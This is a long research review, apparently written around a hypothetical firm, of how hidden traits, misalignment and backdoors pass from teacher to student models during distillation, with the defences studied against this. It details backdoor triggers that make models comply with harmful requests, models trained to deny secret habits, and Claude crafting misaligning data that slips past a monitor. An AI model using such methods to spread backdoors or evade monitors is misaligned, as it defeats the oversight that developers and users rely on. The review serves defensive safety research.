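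The vector doesn't explain everything, since the paper's own interventions account for only part of the effect in Qwen. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) found that students imitate a steering vector when their teacher had one, but not when their teacher had an instruction. The theory is mainly meant to explain the second case. The study also found that adding random noise to the weights of both models multiplied transfer by 2.7 in Gemma and 1.8 in Llama, so the arbitrary details of a model's weights seem to matter a great deal.

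There is also evidence against the vector account's prediction that a preference won't transfer if steering can't induce it. In Qwen2.5-7B, steering towards rabbits or frogs had no effect, and students didn't learn those preferences. But Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, later transferred both preferences strongly in the same model by changing the training settings. An operator therefore can't conclude that a trait is safe just because it fails to transfer in one setup.

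### The dispute over low-rank training

The disagreement over training settings affects how a firm should train its new master. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* found transfer only when training used both LoRA, a form of low-rank training, and an adaptive optimizer. Tang and colleagues found transfer without either condition. An optimizer turns gradients into weight changes. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses one step size for every weight, while adaptive optimizers such as Adam and AdamW give each weight its own, so a few weights with huge gradients can't mask a faint signal in the rest.

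| Study | Student | Teacher's trait came from | Number sequences | Training all weights | Plain SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* | Three models of 7 to 8 billion weights | An instruction | 10,000 | No transfer | No transfer |
| Tang and colleagues | Pythia, 160 million weights | Fine-tuning | 10,000, repeated 20 times | Transfer with SGD, none with AdamW | Transfer |
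| Feng and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | An instruction | Up to 1 million | Transfer with enough data | Transfer with 100,000 sequences |

The studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. None of them found clear transfer from an instructed or fine-tuned teacher when they trained every weight with an adaptive optimizer on about 10,000 sequences. Tang and colleagues got transfer with SGD by using learning rates several hundred times higher than AdamW's. They also measured the exact probability of the teacher's animal, which can reveal a change too small to affect the model's answers. When transfer in that experiment was strong, the students typically ended up giving the correct next token in ordinary text about 3 to 55 times less probability than before training, and no firm would use a master that had deteriorated so far.

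Feng and colleagues' results are more relevant to practice because they used one of the larger models from the first study. With SGD, the student picked up a love of cats when it was trained on 100,000 different sequences, but not when it was trained repeatedly on 10,000 sequences for the same number of steps. The first study's negative results were therefore probably due to its small dataset and its learning rates. Feng and colleagues also explain why Nief and colleagues found transfer strongest at intermediate ranks. Nief and colleagues used one learning rate for every rank, which was much too low for the smallest ranks. With a suitable learning rate for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1.

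Their most important finding is that restraining training can strengthen the transfer. With 25,800 sequences, a student that trained every weight named cats as its favourite animal 3% of the time, while a rank-1 student did so 87% of the time. With 10,000 sequences, a rank-128 student never named cats, but when the researchers added a penalty that kept its weight changes small, it named cats about 80% of the time. They suggest that an unrestrained student can memorise the individual sequences, while a restrained one has to learn a simple change that accounts for them all, such as a preference for cats.

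This is a problem for a firm that wants to avoid catastrophic forgetting, because LoRA and penalties on change are standard ways to prevent it. But the researchers picked the learning rates that gave the most transfer, whereas a firm would pick those that worked best for its own tasks. When Feng and colleagues chose rates by how well students predicted new sequences, preferences for cats and dolphins still transferred, but those for owls and dogs hardly did at any rank. They studied mostly simple preferences, and a more complicated habit may need a higher rank.

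### How much a shared start matters

Tang and colleagues also tested which features the teacher and student must share and found that no single feature was necessary. They counted how many students ended up with a stronger preference for the teacher's animal than any control student, and measured how much that preference had grown in those students.

| What differed between teacher and student | Students above every control | Their median gain, in percentage points |
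|---|---|---|
| Nothing (Pythia) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Size (160 or 410 million weights) | 18% | 1.9 |
| Architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |
| Nothing (OLMo) | 86% | 9.6 |
| Starting weights and training text (OLMo) | 37% | 2.5 |

So Cloud and colleagues were right that a shared starting point makes a large difference, but transfer doesn't require it. They judged each pair of models by the students' answers in a handful of runs, so they would probably have missed a gain of two points. Feng and colleagues found the same pattern in larger models. They trained Qwen and Llama students on a million number sequences from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The Qwen students then named cats in 57% to 80% of answers, while the Llama student did so in a few per cent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training.

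The theorem doesn't explain this weaker transfer. It may happen because models trained on similar text develop some of the same links between numbers and animals. That would fit Tang and colleagues' finding that the frequencies of the numbers alone carried much of the signal in Pythia. This explanation fits less well with *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, which treats the teacher as almost a random network when it writes numbers and concludes that only a student with the same network could decode them.

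Transfer can be strong between some pairs of models even when the average is weak. Among Pythia pairs with different starting weights and data order, the largest gain was 61 points. Transfer also depends on which model is the teacher, because some models pass on preferences well but acquire them poorly. Pythia's checkpoint from step 85,000 of its original training passed on more to later checkpoints than to a copy of itself, so testing how much a model teaches its own copy doesn't show how much it would teach another model.

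### Traits that move together

Most experiments test whether the student acquired the teacher's exact trait. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, also measured what happened to related ones. For a teacher with trait z and a possible answer z′, they calculated

SL(z, z′) = average of log(probability of z′ after training / probability of z′ before)

over ten questions, such as "Name your favorite color." They did this for sets of 30 colours, cities or animals, with five models. The data ranged from two-digit numbers to mathematics solutions and Python code, and each student shared its teacher's starting checkpoint.

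In 75% of 900 cases, another trait increased more in the student than the teacher's own trait did. It was usually a related trait. For example, a teacher that favored emerald raised "green" more than "emerald". With a teacher that favored vermilion, the student's probability of answering "red" grew about 54,000-fold compared with a control student, "scarlet" about 500-fold, and "vermilion" only 1.2-fold. All four red shades had gained by similar amounts early in training, but red and scarlet then gained more than the other two.

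Zhao and Zhong used these results to compare the proposed mechanisms. Steering the original model with the teacher's activation vector predicted the pattern of gains fairly well, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.81 across twelve experiments. Measures based on linked tokens did much worse, with correlations of −0.13 to 0.44.

A student model sometimes learns what its teacher has strong feelings about, but not whether those feelings are positive or negative. Amjith and colleagues trained students on numbers from teachers that either loved or hated cats. When asked which animal they loved, students of the cat-loving teacher named cats 42% of the time and students of the cat-hating teacher 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. But students of teachers that hated owls or the colour crimson rarely named them as favourites. Still, a copy with strong instructions never to offer refunds might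 conceivably pass on a preoccupation with refunds rather than a reluctance to give them. A firm that tests its new master only for the habit it found in the old copy could easily miss a related one.

### Ordinary text between model families

Transfer through ordinary language works much better between unrelated models. Feng and colleagues describe an attack called phantom transfer, in which a teacher model with a hidden preference, such as one for Catholicism, answers everyday instructions. Filters remove every answer that mentions the subject or that an AI judge finds even subtly suggestive of it. The remaining answers still pass the preference to student models from other families.

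The likely reason is that the filters miss some meaning. Feng and colleagues listed words that hint at Catholicism without naming it, such as "grace", "reverence" and "discernment", and found such words in about 1 in 200 examples. A newer AI judge rejected about half of a sample of those examples, but only 2% of the others. After they regenerated the data and filtered it with the newer judge, low-rank students named Catholicism about half as often. They ran this test only once, but it suggests that better filters help with ordinary text, though they would not help with numbers.

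A trait can even pass through text that the teacher didn't write. In logit-linear selection, the teacher only chooses examples from an existing collection, where each prompt x has a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. With s as the instruction that gives the teacher its trait, each pair gets the score

w = log[p(y⁺ | x, s) / p(y⁻ | x, s)] − log[p(y⁺ | x) / p(y⁻ | x)]

If the instruction makes the preferred answer three times as likely as the rejected one, instead of twice as likely, w is log 1.5, or about 0.41. The student then trains on the pairs with the highest scores. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that the resulting traits transfer to different student models. A firm that lets its customer-service copy choose which old conversations to train on could therefore pass on the copy's preferences, even if people wrote every reply.

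### A different base model as a barrier

A firm that wants to train a master on a copy's work could try to keep out the copy's hidden traits by using a master from another model family. For data such as numbers, this should block most of the transfer if the two models are unrelated. But products with different names can come from the same checkpoint, as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o probably did, and a customer may have no way to find out.

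The barrier is much weaker for the data a firm would use. Client letters, explanations and customer conversations are ordinary text, and any capable model can learn from the hints in it. In Tang and Yen's experiment, a Qwen teacher passed its willingness to accept harm to a Granite student even through correct answers to science questions. The barrier is also unreliable if the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. When Tang and colleagues used on-policy distillation on small models, pairs with the same starting point did not consistently transfer traits better than other pairs.

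Changing the base model can also keep skills from transferring, as when Ma and colleagues' student model failed to learn mathematics from a stronger outside model. A firm could instead fine-tune the new master on the copy's written answers. This doesn't require the two models to be so similar, but the firm would then depend on its filters to catch any hints of the copy's traits in those answers.

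## On-policy distillation, backdoors and repeated cycles

In most of these experiments, the student imitated text the teacher had written. If the imaginary firm instead combines its three copies by multi-teacher on-policy distillation, the new master will train on text it generates itself, and the copies will only score that text.

On-policy distillation might keep some of a copy's traits out of the master. The master writes the training text, so the copy's odd choices of words or numbers never enter it, and the copy can only score what the master already tends to write. If the master never misleads customers, a copy that does will have few misleading sentences to reward.

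But the method also exposes the copy's probabilities at every token, which contain much more information than its text. Suppose that at some point in a conversation the customer-service copy offers a refund 4% of the time and the master 2%. Detecting this difference from the copy's text would take hundreds of such conversations. With the probabilities, the master gets a score of log(0.04/0.02), or +0.69, the first time it writes "refund" there.

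### Misaligned teachers

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* compared several ways of learning from the same misaligned teachers. Each teacher was a model fine-tuned on one kind of harmful answer, such as bad medical advice. The students started from the original model and trained on 240 harmless prompts. When the training used the teacher's text, the researchers first filtered out misaligned answers. The table shows how often each model gave misaligned answers after training.

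| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-14B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 52.1% | 49.8% | 46.5% |
| Student fine-tuned on the teacher's text | 29.8% | 27.1% | 26.3% |
| Student of the teacher's full probabilities on that text | 39.9% | 39.7% | 36.0% |
| Student taught by on-policy distillation | 41.2% | 38.9% | 36.5% |

On-policy distillation passed on considerably more misalignment than fine-tuning did, even though the students never saw any text from the teacher. The researchers then filtered out 15% to 20% of the students' own answers before each update. The students ended up just as misaligned, so the training wasn't simply reinforcing harmful answers they happened to write.

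The choice of prompts made a bigger difference. In a test on medical and sports tasks, Llama students gave misaligned answers 67% of the time after on-policy distillation on the general prompts. The rate was 25% after distillation on mathematics problems, even though those students trained on about six times as many answers. The original model's rate was about 7%. So the firm would probably pass on less drift by distilling on tax calculations than on conversations with customers.

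Good behaviour transferred more completely than bad. When the original model taught misaligned students, their misalignment rates fell almost to its own level with all three methods.

### Backdoors under on-policy distillation

A copy with a backdoor behaves well until its trigger appears, so ordinary tests are likely to miss the backdoor. *On-Policy Distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (Fu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a copy could pass its backdoor to a clean student. The teachers were Llama and Qwen models with up to 32 billion weights. Each usually refused harmful requests but answered them when the prompt contained a particular uncommon word. The students trained mostly on ordinary prompts, with the trigger word in a small share of them.

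When only 0.5% of prompts contained the trigger, the students complied with 32% to 72% of triggered harmful requests, depending on the models. The researchers also compared four methods on a 3-billion-weight Llama model, with the trigger in 2% of prompts.

| Method | Complied with the trigger | Complied without it |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy distillation | 89.2% | 15.8% |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's text | 56.7% | 6.7% |
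| Forward KL on the teacher's text | 61.7% | 8.3% |
| Reverse KL on the teacher's text | 53.3% | 16.7% |

On-policy distillation also uses reverse KL, so the last row differs from the first mainly in who wrote the text. The backdoor transferred more strongly when the student wrote it. However, the rates without the trigger varied a lot between runs, and this comparison covers only one pair of models.

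Removing harmful answers from the student's text didn't stop the transfer here either. For each token, Fu and colleagues define

δ = log(teacher's probability with the trigger / teacher's probability without it)

Suppose the teacher begins its answer to a harmful request with "Sorry" 95% of the time without the trigger and 5% of the time with it. Then δ for "Sorry" is ln(0.05/0.95) ≈ −2.94. The student's refusal passes the filter because it contains nothing harmful, but the teacher's score still makes the student less likely to refuse the next triggered request. Averaging the teacher's predictions with and without the trigger removes this difference, and doing so almost eliminated the backdoor.

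Luo, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?*, studied a more deceptive case, in which the teacher is very good at refusing harmful requests unless it sees the trigger. After training with about 30 triggered prompts for every 1,000 clean ones, students with 3 billion weights complied with roughly 67% of triggered requests, and students with 7 billion complied with roughly 50%. Without the trigger, both complied with fewer than 5% of harmful requests, fewer than before training. A firm that ran a standard safety test would conclude that consolidation had made its master safer.

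Stopping training early can also hide the problem. With only ten triggered prompts, the 3-billion-weight student showed almost no sign of the backdoor after eight passes through the data, but complied with about 67% of triggered requests after sixteen. Luo and colleagues suggest that the teacher can directly reward only tokens the student is already likely to produce, and that the two models' likely tokens overlap more as training continues.

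Backdoors generally needed fewer triggered prompts to transfer between identical models than from a larger model to a smaller one. A firm whose copies and master are the same model is therefore at greater risk.

### What the student's trigger looks like

The student may not respond to exactly the same trigger as its teacher. *Inherited or Learned?* (Sumit, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) used ordinary distillation to pass on a harmless backdoor, in which the model gave a fixed refusal after a rare two-letter string. The paper tested each model with that string, with six similar strings and without any of them.

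Some Gemma students responded to the wrong strings more often than their teachers did (26% of the time, up from 14%). Others responded to the trigger only at the end of a prompt, where it had appeared in their training data, although their teachers responded to it anywhere. So if the firm finds a trigger in its old copy, it should also test the new master with similar strings and with the trigger in several positions.

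### Defences

Fu and colleagues propose replacing uncommon words in each prompt with ordinary ones and comparing the teacher's predictions for the two versions. When the predictions differ by more than a set amount, the student learns from the teacher's prediction for the rewritten prompt. This cut compliance with triggered requests from 89% to 15%. An older method that deletes unusual words from prompts left it at 31%, and three methods meant to repair the model's weights left it at 41% to 55%.

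The new defence depends on the trigger being a rare word. A trigger made of common words, or a condition such as the customer's country, might survive the rewriting.

Luo and colleagues tried limiting how large a score any token can receive, a defence that doesn't require guessing the trigger. This delayed the backdoor in several tests but didn't reliably prevent it. Ma and colleagues limit scores in a similar way to keep their training stable, so a firm shouldn't count on that limit for security. How quickly the backdoor appears also depends on the type of score. In one test, students that learned from the teacher's probabilities for several likely tokens at each point complied with over 40% of triggered requests by the twelfth pass, while a student scored only on the token it wrote still showed almost no backdoor.

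### Text and probabilities as channels

A firm could withhold the probabilities and train its master only on the copies' text. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a student model picks up from text alone. The researchers trained some teachers on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and gave others a backdoor that made them refuse ordinary requests. They then trained students on either the teachers' number sequences or their answers to everyday questions. The averages cover four Qwen and Gemma students and, for the backdoor, four triggers.

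| What the student learned from | GPQA score | Refusals with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 26.3% | 2.2% |
| Text of number sequences | 29.4% | 2.1% |
| Text of everyday answers | 31.1% | 1.3% |
| Probabilities on number sequences | 28.2% | 9.9% |
| Probabilities on everyday answers | 31.1% | 31.0% |

The backdoor passed only through probabilities, reaching 85.5% in the worst case, while the knowledge also passed through text. This is probably because knowledge slightly changes much of what a teacher writes, whereas a backdoor barely changes it until the trigger appears.

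The GPQA gains from training on numbers are weak evidence, because students of a teacher without the special training sometimes also gained about two points. The evidence from ARC, another set of science questions, is stronger. The smallest Qwen student rose from 50.0% to 56.3% after learning from the numbers of a teacher with the special training, but fell to 47.4% when the teacher lacked it. Most of these results come from a single training run each.

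Two other studies weaken the apparent case for the firm to use text, which is that it would keep much of the skill and leave the backdoor behind. In Sumit and colleagues' experiment, 5% of the training prompts contained the trigger, and a small Qwen student learned most of the backdoor from the teacher's text alone. It refused 62% of triggered requests, compared with 95% when it also learned from the teacher's probabilities. Llama and Gemma students could learn the same backdoor from 150 triggered examples without any teacher.

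Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, then passed on a backdoor through text that contained no triggers. Their teacher answered in French whenever a prompt included a female name, but the text it wrote for its students contained only number sequences. Students trained on the teacher's probabilities for 90,000 sequences answered 23.5% of prompts with female names in French, and none of those with male names. A student trained only on the numbers reached at most 17.0%, and that took 4.5 million sequences. Passing on a backdoor therefore seems to take many more sequences with text alone than with probabilities, but a company that pools the work of thousands of copies could have enough text for it to happen.

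Withholding the teacher's probabilities can also reduce how much skill a student learns. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher model to predict the outputs of a small random network, a task that no model could have seen before. Students trained on the teacher's probabilities on unrelated text learned part of the skill, while students trained on the text alone learned only the format of the answers. The original model could already count letters, though badly, and training on text alone was enough to raise accuracy on that task from 27% to 60%.

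### Ten generations of one trait

If the firm consolidates every few weeks, each new master produces copies that teach the next master. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues call such a chain a lineage in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026). They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-7B to prefer owls and had each teach a student through filtered number sequences, as in the original owl experiment. Each student then wrote the numbers used to train the next fresh copy of the original model, for ten generations.

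The teachers mentioned owls in every answer about choosing an animal, and the original model never did. The first generation of students mentioned them in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth in 21.1%. The decline slowed over time. Each generation kept on average 86% of the previous one's rate between generations one and five, and 93% between five and ten.

The trait faded even more slowly in the models' activations. The researchers measured how far each student's activations had shifted from the original model's, along the direction in which the teachers' activations had shifted when they acquired a preference for owls. By generation ten, the student's shift was still about 57% of the teacher's.

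With a blank system prompt, the tenth-generation students didn't mention owls in any of 180 answers, but their activations had still moved towards the trait on every prompt. When the researchers added the students' average activation change to the original model's activations, that model began mentioning owls in 19% of answers, again with a blank system prompt. A firm therefore couldn't be sure that an old habit was gone just because its new master showed no sign of it.

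The model of the reset interval assumes that every consolidation removes the same share of drift. Suppose instead that drift fades as the owl preference did. With 12-day cycles, each cycle adds drift that costs 6 units a day. About 56% of it survives the first consolidation, 48% the second and 21% the tenth. After ten cycles, the leftovers together cost

6 × (0.56 + 0.48 + 0.41 + … + 0.21) ≈ 20 units a day

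If 93% of the drift keeps surviving each later consolidation, the cost levels off at about 37. A firm that measured retained drift only at the first consolidation, and assumed the same 56% every time, would expect a cost of only 7.5. At a cost of 37, consolidating every 12 days is worth about 52 units a day, slightly less than the 55 from discarding everything every 86 days.

These rates come from one harmless preference and ordinary fine-tuning. On-policy distillation might retain more. Vo and colleagues also chose two of the three teachers because most of those teachers' answers passed the filter. Another teacher answered mostly in words, which left its student little to train on, and the trait disappeared from that lineage.

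The experiment's conditions were favourable in one respect, because each generation started from the original model, as in a soft reset. If the firm kept training its latest master instead, old drift would already be in the weights, and the training would have to remove it. A study of seven traits by Roe and colleagues, cited by Vo and colleagues, also restarted from the original model each round. The traits usually faded or held steady, and in the few runs where one grew stronger, the model's writing got worse.

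### Model collapse

Worse writing is a sign of model collapse, in which models lose quality and variety over generations of training on model output. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes how common patterns become more common while rare ones disappear. Suppose one in a thousand of the coding copy's answers mentions the fault in the nightly backups, and the next master trains on 1,000 of those answers. The chance that none mentions the fault is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, later masters can't learn about the fault from their predecessors.

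Collapse always makes a model worse, whereas an inherited trait can be harmless and needn't affect the model's skills. Collapse can happen without an unusual teacher, because sampling and training errors accumulate by themselves. Xie and Hu recommend keeping enough human data in every round, which for the firm could mean tax returns that accountants completed. They also suggest watching for less varied answers and lower scores on rare cases. A master could pass both checks and still have inherited a trait from one of its copies. Vo and colleagues leave open whether such a trait would weaken or grow stronger if each generation learned from several sources instead of one.

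## Screening what returns to the master

Before a firm trains a new master, it can test its copies for unwanted traits and decide whose work to use in the training. Direct tests catch the obvious cases. If a customer-service copy misleads test customers, for example, the firm can leave its work out. A copy that hides a habit when questioned is harder to catch.

### Questioning a trial student

Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, questioned a student of the suspect model instead of the suspect model itself. They hoped the student would pick up a secret habit sooner than the tendency to hide it. The teacher models were 14 versions of Llama-3.3-70B, each with a different secret habit, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained to deny it. The students started from the original Llama and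 learned from the teachers' token probabilities on everyday questions.

Depending on how strongly the instructions encouraged disclosure, the teachers admitted their habits in 4% to 22% of answers and the students in 16% to 65%. The student figures are each student's highest rate at any point in training, because some students admitted the habit most often partway through and then apparently learned to hide it too. With the most direct instructions, an AI auditor that didn't know what to look for identified at least the subject of the habit from three answers 78% of the time with students and 38% with teachers.

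False alarms were rare for 12 of the 14 habits. When the teacher had no secret habit, its student appeared to confess to these in at most 1.5% of answers. For the other two, the rate was 16.5%, mostly because a model pressed to name a hidden goal tends to invent one.

The firm's master would make a good trial student, since every copy started from it. But the method seems to need a teacher that can describe its own habit. These teachers had learned their habits from documents about a fictional model. Models that learned the same habits from example conversations rarely described them, even before they were trained to conceal them. A copy that drifts at work also learns from examples, so it may be unable to describe its habits. When teachers were trained to conceal their habits by a different method, their students' average confession rate was only 7%. A confession is therefore a good reason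 to exclude a copy, but a denial is weak evidence that the copy is safe.

### Why filtering by meaning fails

After choosing its teachers, the firm can screen their answers. It can remove every answer that shows a bad habit, but a model trained on the rest can still pick up the habit through subliminal learning. Prasanna and colleagues removed every example that an AI judge thought displayed the teacher's habit, and the students admitted to the habit about as often as before. One teacher became much more cheerful as a conversation went on, a change that can't be seen in a single answer. Its students, trained only on single answers, still admitted to the habit more than 80% of the time.

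Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, help explain why inspecting answers one at a time doesn't work. For an answer r to a prompt p, they calculate

G = log P(r | p, biased instructions) − average of log P(r | p, neutral instructions)

G can be negative for any single answer, but its average over everything a biased teacher might write can't be. In tests on Qwen and Llama models, the correlation between an answer's G and the immediate effect of training on that answer was only 0.05 to 0.27. But when the researchers sorted answers into groups by G and trained a student on each group for 200 steps, the correlation between a group's average G and its student's movement towards the trait was 0.77 to 0.85. The firm would therefore do better to judge large batches than to look for individual bad answers. It also has to suspect a particular trait before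 it can calculate G.

Filters do even worse against data written to pass them. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at Anthropic in which Claude wrote training data meant to misalign a small research model. The data had to get past a monitor similar to those the company uses, and Claude could practise against it. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by hiding the behaviour in fiction and role-play. The researchers deliberately made the test one-sided, and such monitors are only one of Anthropic's defences. A copy at work wouldn't normally get this practice, but a firm would accidentally run a similar search if it had a copy keep rewriting rejected data until it passed.

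### Looking for the effect of the data

Researchers have also tried to work out how training on a dataset would change a model, whatever the text appears to mean. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* describes a method called SALVE, which looks for instructions that would make the original model write the same data. It first replaces the model's instructions with a list of numbers and adjusts the numbers until the model predicts the data well. It then has the model put those numbers into words, and searches sentence by sentence for the wording that best fits the data.

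The researchers tried SALVE on number sequences from teachers told to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls. Of the 20 prompts it recovered, 18 named the right animal. Seven other search methods, none of which had the model verbalise anything, never produced a prompt that named it. SALVE also worked on datasets that had hardly changed their students' preferences, so detecting a trait in the data doesn't mean that the new master would acquire it.

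The best evidence on false alarms comes from a second test, in which SALVE examined pairs of preferred and rejected answers that the researchers had selected to encourage sycophancy or misalignment. For almost every model, at least one of three runs produced a prompt from which an AI auditor could usually identify the trait. On randomly chosen pairs, the auditor's success rate was almost always near zero. But these datasets were built around one strong trait. A description of the tax copy's work might mention only its tax skills and omit a slight tendency to hide uncertainty. The prompts also contain invented details, and one about flattery included unrelated material about carbohydrates.

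Before training, an operator can also compare gradients, which show how the data would change a model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* found that the gradients of data from steered teachers correlated with the vectors used to steer them. To use this as a screening test, the operator would need a candidate vector to compare with and would need to know how strong a correlation harmless data can produce.

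STIFLE, the method of Egan and colleagues, doesn't require the firm to suspect any particular trait. The suspect copy writes answers for several kinds of task, and the firm trains a separate trial student on each set. The copy's trait should change every student's weights by a similar amount, while useful skills should change them by different amounts. If Δ̄ is the average weight change and S is a matrix recording how the changes vary between students, the estimated direction of the trait is

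S⁻¹Δ̄

scaled to a length of 1. In the simplest case, this divides the average change in each direction by its variance.

Suppose three students move by 1.1, 1.1 and 0.8 in the direction of a trait, and by 2, 8 and 5 in the direction of a skill. The average change is 1 for the trait and 5 for the skill, so the skill dominates. Dividing each average by its variance, which is 0.02 for the trait and 6 for the skill, gives 50 for the trait and 0.83 for the skill.

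Egan and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B with hidden animal preferences and ten kinds of task. They estimated the direction from nine tasks and subtracted it from the weight change of a student trained on the tenth. This removed the preference without harming performance on the task. Subtracting the direction five to eight times over made the student mention the animal even in answers to unrelated questions, which would let an operator identify the trait.

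STIFLE always returns some direction, even if the copy has no unwanted trait, so a person has to interpret the result. The direction could reflect a good habit that affects all of the copy's work, such as double-checking figures. STIFLE might also miss a backdoor, because a backdoor affects few answers.

False alarms matter more when there are many copies. Suppose 10 of 1,000 copies have drifted, and a test catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the others. It would flag about 59 copies, of which only nine had drifted. The 90% matches SALVE's result on simple traits, while the 5% is an assumption. By excluding the 50 good copies, the firm would lose few common lessons, but one of those copies might be the only one that had learned about the fault in the nightly backups.

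### When clean data strengthens bad data

Data from one copy that is correctly judged safe may become harmful when the firm adds data from the others. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that poisoned data that has little effect alone can create a backdoor when mixed with clean data of the same kind. In one experiment, a teacher model told to speak German wrote number lists for prompts that all contained the same name. A student model trained only on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added many clean lists from prompts without the name, the student answered in German for 72% of prompts with the name and never for others.

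The researchers suggest that the clean lists, which have the task without the name, show the model that German goes with the name. Without them, every example would have both the name and the same kind of task, and the model couldn't tell which one German goes with. The effect was smaller for misalignment. Adding clean data raised the rate of misaligned answers from 7% to 16% under the instructions used with the bad examples, but didn't change the rate under ordinary instructions.

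Consolidation mixes data in this way. The customer-service copy's conversations might all mention one client, while other copies do similar work for other clients. The firm should therefore screen each copy's contribution and the final mixture, then test a trial master trained on that mixture.

### Penalties for leaving the original model

A firm that can't identify a trait in the data can still limit how far training moves the new master. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, propose liminal training, which minimises

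loss on the teacher's answers + λ × KL divergence from the original model

They set λ to 1 for the first of three passes through the data, then reduce it steadily to zero, so the student stays close to the original model at first and has more freedom later.

They tested this on five models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, which learned mathematics from teacher models that had favourite animals. Ordinary training raised the probability of naming the teacher's animal by an average of 3.3 percentage points, and liminal training raised it by 0.9. Mathematics scores rose by 23.0 points with ordinary training and 22.2 with liminal training. The loss in mathematics gains varied between models, and Llama-3-8B gained 7.3 points less with liminal training.

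In another experiment, a teacher solved mathematics problems in French, and the researchers questioned its student in English. The last column shows retained skill relative to ordinary training.

| Penalty | Answers in French | Mathematics score | Retained skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no training | 5.5% | 29.3% | |
| None | 74.6% | 59.1% | 100% |
| First pass only | 7.3% | 56.4% | 91% |
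| Liminal training | 5.5% | 51.8% | 76% |
| Last pass only | 39.1% | 42.0% | 43% |
| Constant | 4.3% | 38.2% | 30% |

An early penalty kept out nearly all the French and reduced skill much less than a late or constant one did. The French rates are averages over the whole of training, which makes a late penalty look worse, but the late penalty also led to a much lower mathematics score.

It is less clear that liminal training would stop a dangerous trait. Yanagisawa and colleagues couldn't reliably transfer misalignment in their models, so they couldn't test whether the method prevents it. In Kitkana and Arora's digit network, liminal training only delayed the transfer. When Feng and colleagues penalised changes to the weights, a preference for cats transferred more strongly, though liminal training penalises changes in the model's predictions instead.

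If the firm knows which trait it wants to keep out, it can use a narrower penalty. Liu and colleagues measure how far the student has moved towards one trait and penalise the student only when that measure leaves a set range. This cut a Qwen student's rate of malicious answers from 29.55% to 6.45% with almost no loss of accuracy on the training task. A general KL penalty strong enough to do as well lowered accuracy by about 12 points. The narrow penalty lowered accuracy by about four points for Llama students learning from teachers with favourite animals. The training task was to continue number sequences, so the loss on a skill such as tax preparation could be quite different.

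### Changing the examples

The firm can also change how many examples the student sees and how they are worded. Prasanna and colleagues trained Llama-3.3-70B on chat and mathematics answers from a Qwen model with a favourite animal. Every student saw 16,000 examples, counting repeats.

| Training examples | Named the teacher's animal | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 different answers, once each | 34% | 77% |
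| 1,000 different answers, 16 times each | 2% | About the same |
| Prompts reworded | 22% | 78% |
| Answers reworded in sections | 11% | 73% |
| Answers reworded whole | 5% | 53% |

Repeating a smaller set of answers worked best, perhaps because the student memorised their wording. That would fit Feng and colleagues' results with repeated number sequences. But if the firm picks 1,000 of 16,000 answers at random, a lesson that appears in only one of the 16,000 has a one in 16 chance of being included.

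Inoculation prompting also reduced the transfer without hurting performance in mathematics. The researchers told the student during training that it loved owls, then removed the instruction, so that the student would connect the preference with the instruction. This worked well only when the instruction named the trait precisely, and the firm can't name a trait it doesn't know about. Clarke and colleagues used an inoculation prompt in their misalignment experiment, and the extra misalignment appeared when they restored that prompt.

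### Leaving unwanted abilities behind

Distillation can also remove abilities. Developers sometimes train a model to stop showing a dangerous ability, a process called unlearning, but the ability can remain hidden in the weights. Prasanna and colleagues cite Lee and colleagues (2025), who found that when such a model is distilled into a fresh student, the student does not acquire the hidden ability. The student imitates the teacher's behavior, and the teacher no longer uses the ability.

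Unlike the student in the owl experiment, a fresh student doesn't share its teacher's starting weights. But it also starts without anything the master had learned, so training it would take far more data and compute. Randomising only part of the master's weights would presumably take less of both but leave more of the unwanted ability in place. In either case, the firm must first find the ability and suppress it in the teacher's outputs.

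### Testing a master for unknown traits

If the firm doesn't know which traits to look for, it can at least check how the new master differs from the old one. It also needs a control, such as a student trained on the old master's own answers to the same prompts. Yanagisawa and colleagues found that models' preferences shifted even when they trained on data from a neutral teacher. The shifts were larger for animals that the original model was more likely to name, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.87. Without a control, the firm could mistake such a shift for a trait inherited from a copy.

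Tests can also put a likely upper limit on how often a visible fault occurs. If the new master misleads one customer in 1,000, there is about a 95% chance that 3,000 randomly chosen test conversations will include at least one case. If they include none, a rate above one in 1,000 is unlikely. But even at one in 1,000, a firm that handles 100,000 conversations a day could still mislead 100 customers daily. The result also covers only the kinds of conversation in the test and the faults that testers would recognise. It is almost no evidence against a backdoor whose trigger never came up.

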